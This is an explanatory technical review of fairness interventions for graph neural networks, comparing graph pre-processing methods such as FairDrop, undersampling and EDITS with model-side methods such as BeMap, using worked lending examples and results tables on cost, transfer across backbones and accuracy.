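# Pre-processing and model-side fairness interventions for graph neural networks: cost, transfer across models, and accuracy

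## How graph neural networks come to treat groups differently, and where one can intervene

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. In a lender's records, the nodes might be applicants, with an edge between any two who share an employer or a guarantor. Each node also has features, such as income or years in a job. The most common task is node classification. For example, the lender knows whether some applicants repaid, and the GNN predicts whether the others will. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, distinguish a transductive setting, where the nodes awaiting a prediction are already in the graph during training, from an inductive one, where they are added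 afterwards, as new loan applicants are.

GNNs are used for credit scoring and for predicting reoffending (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026, *FairProp*), where their predictions matter a good deal to the people concerned. A lender may find that its network approves applicants from one ethnic group much more often than those from another, partly because of the edges in the graph. The feature that defines the groups, such as race, gender, age or region, is called the sensitive attribute. Researchers have tried to narrow such gaps by changing the graph before training (pre-processing) and by changing the training objective or the network itself (model-side intervention, which many papers call in-processing). Anyone choosing between them needs to know how much computation and data each needs, whether a remedy that works for one network also works for another, and how each affects accuracy.

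### Message passing and the common designs

A GNN gives every node a representation, a list of numbers that at the start is simply the node's features. It then repeats one step, message passing, in which each node gathers its neighbours' representations and combines them with its own:

new representation of v = COMBINE(current representation of v, AGGREGATE(current representations of v's neighbours))

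Each repetition is a layer. After one layer, an applicant's representation reflects their direct contacts, and after two it also reflects contacts of contacts. A final classifier turns the final representation into a yes or no. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions until the predictions fit the known labels.

Designs differ in which two functions they use. In fairness papers, the design underneath an intervention is called the backbone, and a few recur. The graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours together. One layer is H′ = σ(ÃHW), where the rows of H are the current representations, W holds the learned weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and Ã is the table of edges, with each node also linked to itself and the entries rescaled for the number of neighbours. The graph attention network (GAT) also averages, but learns how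 much weight each neighbour gets. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours. H2GCN does the same, and also summarises direct and more distant neighbours separately. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds neighbours up instead of averaging them, so the size of the neighbourhood affects the result. APPNP first runs an ordinary network on each node's features, then spreads the outputs along the edges; at every step a node keeps a fixed share of its original output and takes the rest from its neighbourhood.

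How a design treats a node's own features affects fairness. In a GCN, if a person has 15 friends who are about equally well connected, the person's own features make up roughly one sixteenth of the average computed for them. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, class GCN and GAT as designs that assume homophily, the tendency of edges to join similar nodes. Homophily is usually measured as the share of edges whose two ends match, which here means that they have the same value of the sensitive attribute.

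### Two measures of the gap

Most of this literature reports the two measures that Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, applied to GNNs. Write y for a node's true label, ŷ for the prediction and s for the group, with 1 as the favourable outcome. The statistical parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive prediction (some papers write ΔDP):

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

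The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among nodes whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Take a lender with 200 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would default, and approved | 8 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 36% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 75% |
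| Wrong decisions | 14 | 16 |

ΔSP is 26 percentage points and ΔEO is 15. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 applicants from A and 40 from B, which gives a ΔSP of 20 points and a ΔEO of zero. A lender who approved everybody would have zero for both gaps but be wrong about half the applicants. Any classifier that gives every node the most common label (a majority-class predictor) also has zero for both, so a small gap means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

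### How averaging over neighbours separates groups

Dai and Wang built two graphs, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, from a Slovak social network, with region as the sensitive attribute and a person's field of work as the label. A third, much smaller graph links NBA players through Twitter, with US or overseas as the sensitive attribute and whether a player earns more than the median as the label. In Pokec-z, 842,961 of 882,765 edges (about 95%) join people from the same region. Given the sizes of the two groups, that share would be about 54% if users had made friends without regard to region. In the NBA graph, 73% of edges join players from the same group, compared with 61% expected by chance, so the tendency to connect within groups is far weaker than the 73% alone suggests.

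An example with one feature shows how message passing affects such a tilt. Suppose two groups of equal size have means of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each node now replaces its value with the average over 16 neighbours, 80% of whom come from its own group. The expected average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for the higher group and 0.44 for the lower. The difference in means falls from 0.2 to 0.12, but averaging 16 independent values also divides the standard deviation by √16, to about 0.10. The groups become easier to tell apart because the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 1.2. If the values follow a bell curve, someone guessing a node's group from this feature alone would be right 60% of the time before the averaging and 73% after it.

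In general, if a share h of each node's k neighbours comes from its own group, averaging multiplies the difference in means by 2h − 1 and divides the scatter by √k. The groups become easier to separate when (2h − 1)² × k is greater than 1; in the example it is 0.36 × 16, or about 5.8. *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) proves a condition of this form for GCN-style averaging on random graphs, allowing for groups of unequal size. Homophily therefore does not always make matters worse, contrary to common belief. With 16 neighbours, the same-group share has to exceed 62.5% before averaging makes the groups easier to separate, and with four neighbours it has to exceed 75%. Large or dense graphs meet this condition more easily.

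Below the homophily threshold, averaging helps by reducing the difference between groups. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) explains that with less homophily, more neighbours come from the other group, and aggregation makes the groups' representations more similar. In the example, an even mix would erase the difference in means. But if only 20% of neighbours came from a node's own group, the difference would reappear with its sign reversed, and the groups would be as easy to separate as at 80%.

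Real neighbours are alike in more than group membership, so their values are not independent and the scatter shrinks less than it does here. Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) also prove in *BeMap* that message passing pulls nodes towards the centre of their own group, and does so faster when nodes have more neighbours. The proof assumes the two centres stay fixed, which is accurate only where few edges connect the groups. Jiang and colleagues' condition allows the centres to move.

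Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and an otherwise identical network without message passing on Pokec-z, withholding the sensitive attribute from both. They then froze the first layers and trained a simple classifier to guess each person's region from the output. The classifier always guessed the larger region when given the output of the network without message passing, but with the GCN's output it did much better on people whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller region. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same leak, in which the sensitive information remains in the edges after its column is deleted from the features, and message passing puts it back.

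A classifier can have information about a node's group without using it. To test whether predictions differ between groups, Dai and Wang compared four models over five runs each. One used only the node's own features. Another also used an embedding, a numerical summary of the node's position in the graph, but did no message passing. The other two were a GCN and a GAT.

| Percent, or percentage points for gaps | Features only | Features and embedding | GCN | GAT |
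|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Pokec-z ΔSP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z ΔEO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| NBA accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| NBA ΔSP | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| NBA ΔEO | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

On Pokec-z, the gap grows when the model gains any access to the edges, and grows again with message passing. Part of the rise in ΔSP may come from better accuracy, since a more accurate classifier reproduces more of any real difference between the groups' labels. Better accuracy cannot explain the rise in ΔEO, because a perfect classifier would have a ΔEO of zero. The NBA results are much less reliable. The test set has about 200 players, roughly 50 of them in the smaller group, so the standard error of a difference in rates is about eight percentage points. An unbiased classifier could easily produce the NBA values of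 ΔSP.

Aggregation alone can produce gaps between groups. Loveland and colleagues found gaps in generated graphs of 1,000 nodes where both classes and both groups were equally common and group had no bearing on class, so any systematic gap had to come from aggregation. Designs that keep a node's own features separate (GraphSAGE, H2GCN and two others) had smaller gaps and higher predictive performance than GCN, GAT and a simplified GCN. This held in nearly every kind of neighbourhood, and the advantage was largest where at least 80% or at most 20% of neighbours shared the node's group, which is where the arithmetic above gives the sharpest separation. When Loveland and colleagues cut the link between features and group to a quarter of its full strength, the gaps of the averaging designs barely changed. The experiment shows that two networks can produce quite different gaps from the same graph,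 but it does not rank individual backbones because the results were pooled by family.

### What equal approval rates cost

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the groups differ in their base rates, a group's base rate being the share of its members whose true label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive the limit in a few lines. Within any one group, the rate of positive predictions can differ from the base rate only through people whom the classifier gets wrong, so the distance between those two rates is at most the group's error rate. To get from group A's base rate to group B's, one can go by way of the predictions: from A's base rate to A's prediction rate, across to B's prediction rate, and from there to B's base rate. By the triangle inequality the direct distance is no longer than the detour, so

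difference in base rates ≤ error rate of A + ΔSP + error rate of B

With the lender's base rates of 60% and 40%, a ΔSP of zero means the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points. The lender can reach this minimum by approving 50 of 100 applicants from each group, choosing those who would repay wherever possible. It then rejects ten applicants in group A who would repay and approves ten in group B who would not, so each group has an error rate of 10%. Opportunity is still unequal, because only 83% of the applicants in A who would repay get a loan, compared with all of those in B, which gives a ΔEO of 17 points.

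The bound applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, which can be large even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose A makes up 90% of applicants and the lender approves 60% of each group. The lender can then make no errors on A and have an error rate of 20% on B, and overall accuracy is still 98%.

If the base rates are equal, the inequality holds for any classifier and puts no limit on accuracy. A fairness intervention can still reduce accuracy, because the features may predict repayment well in one group and badly in the other, or because a clumsy method can destroy useful information in both. The bound does not apply to ΔEO. "Error" here means disagreement with the recorded labels, which may result from past discrimination.

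Even when base rates differ, a classifier can sometimes move much closer to parity with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon tested an adversarial method on census records where 31% of men and 11% of women had a high income. The method trains a classifier so that a second network cannot recover the group from the classifier's internal representation. As they increased the adversarial penalty, ΔSP fell from 19 points to 3, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A further tenfold increase in the penalty raised the error to 20.1% and reduced ΔSP by less than half a point. The original classifier already made more errors than the bound requires, and most of the gap could be closed without adding many more.

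### Places to intervene

One can intervene at four points between the raw data and the final decision. One can edit the input graph, for example by deleting edges within groups, as FairDrop does. One can also add a term to the training objective that penalises group differences, or alter the architecture so that message passing keeps the groups' representations similar. Finally, one can leave the trained network alone and adjust its outputs. The survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same scheme, except that it treats objective and architecture together as "in-training" and adds a hybrid class for combinations.

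Some methods are harder to classify than this scheme suggests. FairGNN, Dai and Wang's adversarial method, is a model-side method because its classifier and adversary train together, although Chen and colleagues' overview table lists it under post-processing. BeMap also belongs on the model side. It resembles pre-processing in that it deletes edges to balance the groups in each neighbourhood, but it draws a new sample of edges in every round of training and leaves no edited graph for anyone else to use.

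These interventions need data on group membership, which a lender or a platform may not have. A method that balances each neighbourhood, for example, needs to know the group of every neighbour. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. They designed FairGNN to start from a small number of people whose group is known, 200 in each Pokec graph, and estimate the group of the rest.

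### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Papers often describe a fairness method as model-agnostic, and the word covers three different claims.

Transfer across models can mean that a method runs with any backbone. FairGNN transfers in this sense because its classifier can be any GNN that follows the aggregate-and-combine pattern. A lender that moves from GCN to GraphSAGE can keep using FairGNN but has to run the whole method again.

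It can also mean that the method's output is reusable. An edited graph can be saved and used to train any GNN, while adding a penalty to the training objective produces only the one trained network.

The strictest meaning is that the fairness gain holds on any backbone, which only experiments can test. BeMap runs on both GCN and GAT, and Lin and colleagues' experiments show how much results can differ even between those two. Their graphs include Recidivism, whose nodes are defendants released on bail, and Credit, whose nodes are credit-card holders. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

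| Graph | GCN | GCN with BeMap | GAT | GAT with BeMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.6 / 8.9 | 68.9 / 1.5 | 64.2 / 11.6 | 66.9 / 1.0 |
| Recidivism | 85.9 / 8.5 | 77.7 / 1.8 | 88.7 / 7.5 | 71.8 / 3.7 |
| Credit | 75.8 / 17.9 | 72.6 / 10.7 | 70.6 / 10.9 | 76.7 / 7.9 |

BeMap narrows the ΔSP gap in every row, but its effect on accuracy varies with the model and dataset. On Recidivism, it lowers accuracy by eight points for GCN and 17 for GAT, while on Credit, GCN loses three points and GAT gains six.

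### The case for editing the graph first

Pre-processing appeals to organisations that train many models on one graph. The argument for it assumes that the bias lies in the data, that one edit removes it, that every later model benefits, and that the organisation has to do the work only once. *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (2022) makes the strong form of this argument, which is that every GNN works through neighbourhoods, so any model trained on fair neighbourhoods will be fairer.

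Zhao and Gordon show that the ΔSP of any classifier is at most the total variation distance between the groups' inputs, meaning the largest difference between the groups in how often a yes-or-no test on the input gives a yes. The bound holds because processing data cannot increase the difference between two distributions. If the groups' inputs have identical distributions, every classifier has a ΔSP of zero. For a GNN, however, the input is a node's features together with its whole surrounding neighbourhood, and no realistic edit makes their distribution identical across groups.

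Partially editing a graph lowers the maximum possible ΔSP but does not eliminate it. In the averaging example, where 80% of neighbours share a node's group, a network that sees only the neighbours' average could have a ΔSP of up to 45 points. Rewiring the graph to reduce that share to 65% lowers the maximum to 24. For a design like GraphSAGE, which also keeps the node's own value, the maximum on the same rewired graph is about 30, because changing the edges does not remove the group information in that value. These are worst cases, not predictions of what training will produce, and Loveland and colleagues found GraphSAGE's family to be the fairer one in practice. Still, they show why one edited graph may not help all backbones equally. Loveland and colleagues' balanced graphs also directly challenge the premise that the bias lies in the data.

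Pre-processing may also reduce accuracy. Kariotakis and Konar object that edges carry information about both the task and the group, so correcting for group information disturbs task information, and pre-processing does this without reference to the task. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* reports that rewiring for fairness can lower accuracy, and that the standard rewiring methods that raise accuracy reduce fairness.

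Kariotakis and Konar point out that choosing which edges to change is a computationally demanding combinatorial problem. If the edit takes E hours and a model-side method adds M hours to each training run, editing takes less total time after more than E/M runs, provided the graph stays the same. But a lender's graph changes as new applicants bring new edges, and unless the lender edits those too, the network makes its predictions on a graph unlike the one it trained on.

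## Removing edges and nodes before training: FairDrop and undersampling

The simplest edits to a graph are deletions. FairDrop deletes edges, mostly those that join members of the same group. Undersampling deletes training nodes from combinations of group and label that are too common. Both methods take very little computation because they have no parameters to learn, but their main drawback is that they discard data.

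### How FairDrop picks edges

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, set out to counter homophily in the sensitive attribute. Their method has three steps:

1. Mark each edge 1 if its ends belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same group.
2. Flip each mark with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1/2.
3. Delete every edge whose mark is now 0.

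The second step is based on randomised response, a survey technique in which a coin toss decides whether people answer a sensitive question honestly. The step keeps each cross-group edge with probability 1/2 + δ and each same-group edge with probability 1/2 − δ. At δ = 0, it drops half of all edges on average, regardless of group, which is ordinary edge dropout, a common guard against overfitting. At δ = 1/2, it drops every same-group edge and keeps every cross-group edge.

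In the earlier averaging example, a node has 16 neighbours, of which on average 80% (12.8) come from its own group and 3.2 from the other. With δ = 0.3, FairDrop keeps on average a fifth of the same-group edges and four fifths of the cross-group edges, which leaves 2.56 of each. The expected average is now 0.5 for both groups. But only 5.12 neighbours remain, 32% of the original 16, and the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

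The extra scatter can reduce accuracy. Suppose a second feature is as informative about the label as the first is about the group. Its mean is 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other, 80% of a node's neighbours share its class, and class is independent of group. FairDrop doesn't change the mix of classes among the neighbours, but it leaves fewer neighbours to average. A guess at the label based on that average would be right 73% of the time before FairDrop removes edges and 63% afterwards, barely better than the 60% for a guess based on the node's own value.

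| Setting | Neighbours left | Share from own group | Correct guesses of group | Correct guesses of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16 | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| δ = 0 | 8 | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| δ = 0.25 | 5.6 | 57% | 53% | 64% |
| δ = 0.3 | 5.1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| δ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 0% | 67% | 61% |

In this example, the top of the range is worse than deleting edges at random, although Spinelli and colleagues describe it as maximum fairness. Only cross-group neighbours are left, so each node's average reflects the opposite group, which identifies the node's own group just as well. In general, if a share h of edges join members of the same group, the neighbourhoods balance at δ = h − 1/2, and a share 2h(1 − h) of the edges survives. On Pokec-z, where h is about 95%, they balance at a δ of about 0.45, which leaves roughly 9% of the edges, or about two friends for a person who had 25.

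Some group information remains even at the balance point, because a GCN also averages in the node's own value, which now makes up about a sixth of the total instead of a seventeenth. If FairDrop stops after training, as ordinary dropout does, the finished network makes its predictions on neighbourhoods that are 80% same-group again, and the difference between the groups' averages returns.

### The evidence for FairDrop

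Spinelli and colleagues mainly tested link prediction, where a model predicts whether two nodes share an edge, and did not test node classification. They used three citation networks, with an article's subject category as the sensitive attribute. The gap below is the difference between how often the model predicts a link for pairs in the same category and for pairs in different categories. An accurate model will have a large gap if articles mostly cite their own category. All results are averages over ten runs, with δ fixed at 0.25.

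| | Cora accuracy (%) | Cora gap (points) | Citeseer gap (points) | PubMed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.0 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| GCN, random dropout | 82.4 | 56.4 | 44.9 | 43.7 |
| GCN, FairDrop | 82.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| GAT | 80.2 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 42.3 |
| GAT, random dropout | 80.5 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| GAT, FairDrop | 79.2 | 48.9 | 42.9 | 37.4 |

The improvement was clear only for GAT on Cora and PubMed, where it was five to six points. With GCN it never exceeded 1.5 points over the unedited graph, and on Citeseer neither network improved on this measure. FairAdj, which learns a new table of edges during training, cut the Cora gap to 32 points in its stronger configuration, but its accuracy was only 72%. It took 41 seconds to train on Cora, compared with two seconds for FairDrop.

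A second experiment tested how much group information remains in node embeddings. On a Facebook graph of 4,039 users, classifiers given one user's embedding guessed gender correctly 50–51% of the time after FairDrop, no better than chance, and 52–59% of the time after two rival methods. But a neural network given the embeddings of both ends of an edge was right 99% of the time. The same users appear in many edges, so the network may have learned to recognise individuals.

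Results for node classification come from Lin and colleagues, who used FairDrop as one of the baselines for BeMap. On Pokec-z, FairDrop had a ΔSP of 9.5 points and an accuracy of 67.5%, against 8.9 points and 70.6% for a plain GCN, so it lost accuracy without narrowing the gap. This may be because, at the original δ of 0.25, more than 85% of the surviving edges in Pokec-z would still join people from the same region. On Credit, ΔSP fell from 17.9 to 14.2 points, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.4% and varied widely between runs. On Recidivism, ΔSP fell from 8.5 to 6.8 points and accuracy rose by six points, to 91.8%. Such a large rise probably has more to do with differences in training set-up than with deleting edges, since Lin and colleagues ran each baseline with the default settings of its released code.

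### Undersampling

Undersampling works on the labels instead of the edges. With two groups and two labels, there are four combinations of group and label. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, argue that unequal numbers of training nodes in these combinations are a significant source of unfairness, because the larger combinations have more influence on the network's weights. Undersampling drops training nodes at random from the larger combinations until they are the same size as the smallest.

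For the lender with 100 applicants in each group, 60 of whom would repay in A and 40 in B, undersampling drops 20 people who would repay from A and 20 who would default from B. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%. Group membership on its own no longer helps to predict repayment in the training data, so the network gains less from learning a proxy for it. But undersampling does not push the groups' approval rates together. The base rates among real applicants are still 60% and 40%, so a network that identified repayers perfectly would still have a ΔSP of 20 points.

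Undersampling can discard most of the data. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, counts the nodes in each combination of label and group for several common graphs. In Credit, where the groups are age bands, the four combinations contain 21,409, 5,906, 1,955 and 730 people. Cutting all four to the size of the smallest leaves 2,920 of 30,000 people, a loss of 90%. However, equal base rates are enough to make label and group statistically independent, and achieving them here requires removing far fewer people. Dropping 5,592 people from the largest combination brings both base rates to 73% and keeps 81% of the data. Sasaki does not specify which rule the benchmark's undersampling follows.

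Balancing the sample changes the training signal most when base rates differ most between groups. In Sasaki's graph of people from Wikidata, the task is to identify politicians, who make up 77% of the labelled men and 21% of the labelled women. Gender is a strong predictor in the full data, but balancing removes that signal, so a network trained on the balanced sample may well be less accurate on the full population.

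Deleting a node from a graph can mean either ignoring its label in training but leaving it in place, so that its neighbours still receive its features, or removing it along with its edges. Removing it does far more damage because an edge survives only if both of its ends do, so keeping a random 10% of nodes keeps about 1% of edges.

Li and colleagues discuss two ways of rebalancing without deleting anything. Over-sampling duplicates nodes from the small combinations, but it is unclear which edges a duplicate should have. Reweighting makes each node in a small combination count more in training. Both methods can lead to overfitting, but Li and colleagues found that they matched or beat specialised fair GNNs on three graphs, with no extra settings to tune.

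### Edits that continue during training

In the original experiments, FairDrop draws a new copy of the graph in every epoch (one round of training), so the editing continues throughout training. Spinelli and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Sasaki all classify it as pre-processing. If pre-processing has to finish before training starts, though, FairDrop as published belongs on the model side with BeMap, which Chen and colleagues do classify as in-training.

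FairDrop could easily be transferred between models, however, because its draws depend only on the edges and the groups, not on the network's weights or training objective. One can make a single draw in advance, save the resulting graph and train any GNN on it, but this loses more information. A single draw at δ = 0.3 permanently removes 68% of the edges in the example, whereas with a new draw in each of 200 epochs, a same-group edge is used in about 40 of them. FairDrop also combines easily with methods that change the training objective, because it leaves the objective alone. Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *Fair graph representation learning*, pair biased edge dropout with one such method, NIFTY.

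BeMap differs from FairDrop mainly in that it samples node by node. FairDrop applies one δ to the whole graph, which balances neighbourhoods only on average, and Lin and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee balance for any particular node. BeMap keeps all the neighbours from whichever group is scarcer around a node and samples an equal number from the other, counting the node itself. If all the neighbours belong to one group, balance is impossible, so BeMap keeps a quarter of them, with a minimum of four. The table shows the results for three nodes with 16 neighbours each, with own-group neighbours listed first.

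| Original neighbours | FairDrop, δ = 0.3 (average) | BeMap (counting the node itself) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 3 | 2.6 and 2.4 | 3 and 3 |
| 8 and 8 | 1.6 and 6.4 | 8 and 8 |
| 16 and 0 | 3.2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

FairDrop creates an imbalance in the second neighbourhood where there was none. Neither method can do much for the third.

The minimum of four comes from a proof for a simplified GCN on random graphs. If every neighbourhood has the same mix of groups, message passing pulls all nodes towards one common centre instead of a separate centre for each group, and with at least four members in each neighbourhood, the spread around that centre is guaranteed to shrink. But in a two-layer model, a node is also affected by its neighbours' neighbours. BeMap therefore favours neighbours whose own surroundings are balanced. It picks each neighbour with a probability proportional to 1/(d + 1), where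 d is the difference between the number of nodes from each group within two hops of that neighbour. On Pokec-z, this reduced ΔSP to 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 when every neighbour had the same chance of being picked, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On Recidivism, it reduced ΔSP from 4.4 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.7%.

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model-side method that starts like pre-processing. Before training, it marks each same-group edge that touches a well-connected node or forms part of a triangle. At every layer of the network, each marked edge either drops out, with a probability of 10–30%, or passes on its message at 70–90% of full strength. The training objective also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predictions.

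Even at its strongest setting, the filter leaves a marked edge with 49% of its weight on average. If every same-group edge in the averaging example were marked, a node's own group would still supply 66% of what it receives. Experiments that removed one component at a time suggest that the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in ΔSP. Without the penalty, ΔSP rose from 3.4 to 21.8 points on Income, a graph of census records, and from 1.5 to 8.9 on Credit. Without the filter, ΔSP rose substantially only on the NBA graph, from 2.3 to 9.2 points, and its test set has only about 100 players. On the other four graphs, filtering the same number of randomly chosen edges gave a slightly lower ΔSP than filtering the marked ones, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the gains come from targeting particular edges.

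### Computation and knowledge of the groups

| Method | What it removes | Computation | Whose group it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairDrop | At the balance point, all but 2h(1 − h) of the edges | One comparison and one random draw per edge, every epoch | Both ends of every edge |
| Undersampling, all combinations equal | All but four times the smallest combination of training nodes | One count of the labelled nodes | Labelled training nodes |
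| BeMap | The surplus of the commoner group in each neighbourhood | One count of each node's surroundings, then a new sample every epoch | Every node within as many hops as the network has layers |
| Subgraph filtering | 10–30% of marked edges at each layer | One search for well-connected nodes and triangles | Both ends of every edge, in training only |

These methods need little computation, and deleting edges can speed up training because message passing takes longer on graphs with more edges. Missing group data is a bigger obstacle, especially for methods that work on edges. If a platform knows the group of a random 14% of its users, it can undersample among those users. But it knows the groups of both users for only about 2% of its edges, so FairDrop could not classify the other 98% as within-group or between-group.

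## Learning a less biased graph before training: EDITS

FairDrop deletes edges at random, whereas *EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned search. It measures how much the groups' data differ, then looks for changes to features and edges that reduce the difference. The output is a new graph that can be used to train any GNN.

EDITS changes both the features and the links because of two experiments on generated graphs of 1,000 people, half men and half women. In the first, men and women had very different feature values but formed links at random, and GCN-style averaging brought the two groups' values closer together. In the second, features had the same distribution in both groups, but the men with the highest values linked mainly to each other, as did the women with the lowest. Here averaging pulled the groups apart, raising the men's average and lowering the women's. This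 happened because the two closed communities kept their extreme values, while the remaining men, who had below-average values, and the remaining women, who had above-average ones, mixed and moved towards the middle.

### Measuring how far apart the groups are

EDITS measures the difference between two groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's values must move to match the other group's distribution. For a single feature and two groups of equal size, sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences gives this distance. If group A has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and group B has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.2. If B has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the means are equal, but the distance is about 0.13 because A is more spread out.

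Attribute bias is this distance averaged over all M features, after rescaling them to a common range:

attribute bias = (1/M) × Σ W(feature m in group 0, feature m in group 1)

Structural bias is the same average, taken after the features have spread along the edges. Let S be the table of edges, rescaled for the number of neighbours as in a GCN, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every value as it is. Then P = αS + (1 − α)I mixes each node's value with its neighbours' values; Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5. They add up the results of one to H rounds of mixing:

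R = (β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H) X

The columns of R replace the original features X, and the weights β usually decrease with distance so that nearby nodes count most.

### Learning the edits

EDITS learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature and a new table of edges, whose entries can be fractions during the search. For each feature, every node has a short record of its own value, its value after one round of mixing, after two rounds, and so on. EDITS aims to give these records the same distribution in both groups.

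Sorting no longer works when each node has several numbers, so EDITS relies on an equivalent definition. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in average output between the groups that any function f can produce, provided that f never changes faster than its input. A small neural network for each feature serves as f, and limits on its weights keep it from becoming too steep. Each round of the search has three steps:

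1. Adjust the small networks to increase the difference between the groups' average outputs.
2. Adjust the feature weights to reduce that difference. One penalty keeps the new features close to the originals, and another pushes weights towards zero.
3. Adjust the table of edges to reduce the difference, with similar penalties for straying from the original graph and for having many edges.

The search runs for 500 rounds on most graphs. EDITS then sets a chosen number of the smallest feature weights to zero and turns the fractional table back into a graph of ordinary edges. It adds an edge between an unconnected pair if the pair's increase exceeds a set fraction, r, of the largest increase for any such pair. If r is 0.5 and the largest increase is 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2. EDITS deletes existing edges by the same rule, using the largest decrease, and restores everything else to its original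 value. Because the cut-offs depend on the largest changes, the number of edges that will change is not fixed in advance. Rounding may also undo some of the search's gains, because the search optimises the fractional table.

EDITS needs no labels, but Dong and colleagues assume that the group of every node is known. A platform that knows the groups of only some users could in principle compare the distributions among those users, which is easier than finding edges where it knows the groups of both users. Dong and colleagues did not test this.

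### The original tests

Dong and colleagues trained GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN on six graphs before and after editing. UCSD34 is a Facebook network of students, with each student's major as the label. German is a network of 1,000 clients of a German bank, linked when their accounts are similar. Gender is the sensitive attribute in both. They reported F1 and AUC instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

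| Graph | Backbone | AUC (%) | ΔSP (points) | ΔEO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 67.8 → 67.4 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 4.9 → 2.9 |
| | GraphSAGE | 68.0 → 66.4 | 7.1 → 2.9 | 6.4 → 2.5 |
| | GIN | 66.7 → 65.6 | 5.2 → 1.9 | 4.7 → 2.1 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 63.2 → 61.8 | 3.4 → 0.9 | 4.0 → 1.1 |
| | GraphSAGE | 64.1 → 62.1 | 3.9 → 2.1 | 2.6 → 1.8 |
| | GIN | 62.5 → 61.6 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 4.5 → 0.5 |
| UCSD34 | GCN | 63.3 → 62.4 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 1.4 → 0.4 |
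| | GraphSAGE | 62.6 → 62.8 | 1.3 → 0.4 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| | GIN | 62.6 → 64.5 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 0.5 |
| German | GCN | 74.5 → 71.0 | 43.1 → 2.0 | 33.8 → 0.6 |
| | GraphSAGE | 75.3 → 73.2 | 26.8 → 8.3 | 20.7 → 3.8 |
| | GIN | 71.4 → 71.5 | 18.6 → 1.3 | 11.3 → 2.9 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.6 → 70.2 | 12.9 → 9.1 | 10.7 → 7.9 |
| | GraphSAGE | 75.0 → 75.3 | 17.0 → 12.3 | 15.3 → 9.6 |
| | GIN | 73.8 → 72.1 | 12.2 → 8.8 | 9.5 → 7.2 |
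| Recidivism | GCN | 86.9 → 86.0 | 7.9 → 5.4 | 5.6 → 3.4 |
| | GraphSAGE | 88.1 → 88.2 | 2.4 → 0.8 | 3.0 → 1.0 |
| | GIN | 82.4 → 81.6 | 10.0 → 5.0 | 6.1 → 5.5 |

Both gaps narrowed in all 18 combinations. AUC fell in 13 of them, by at most 3.5 points. In a separate test on four graphs, two of them generated, editing only the edges narrowed the gap more than editing only the features.

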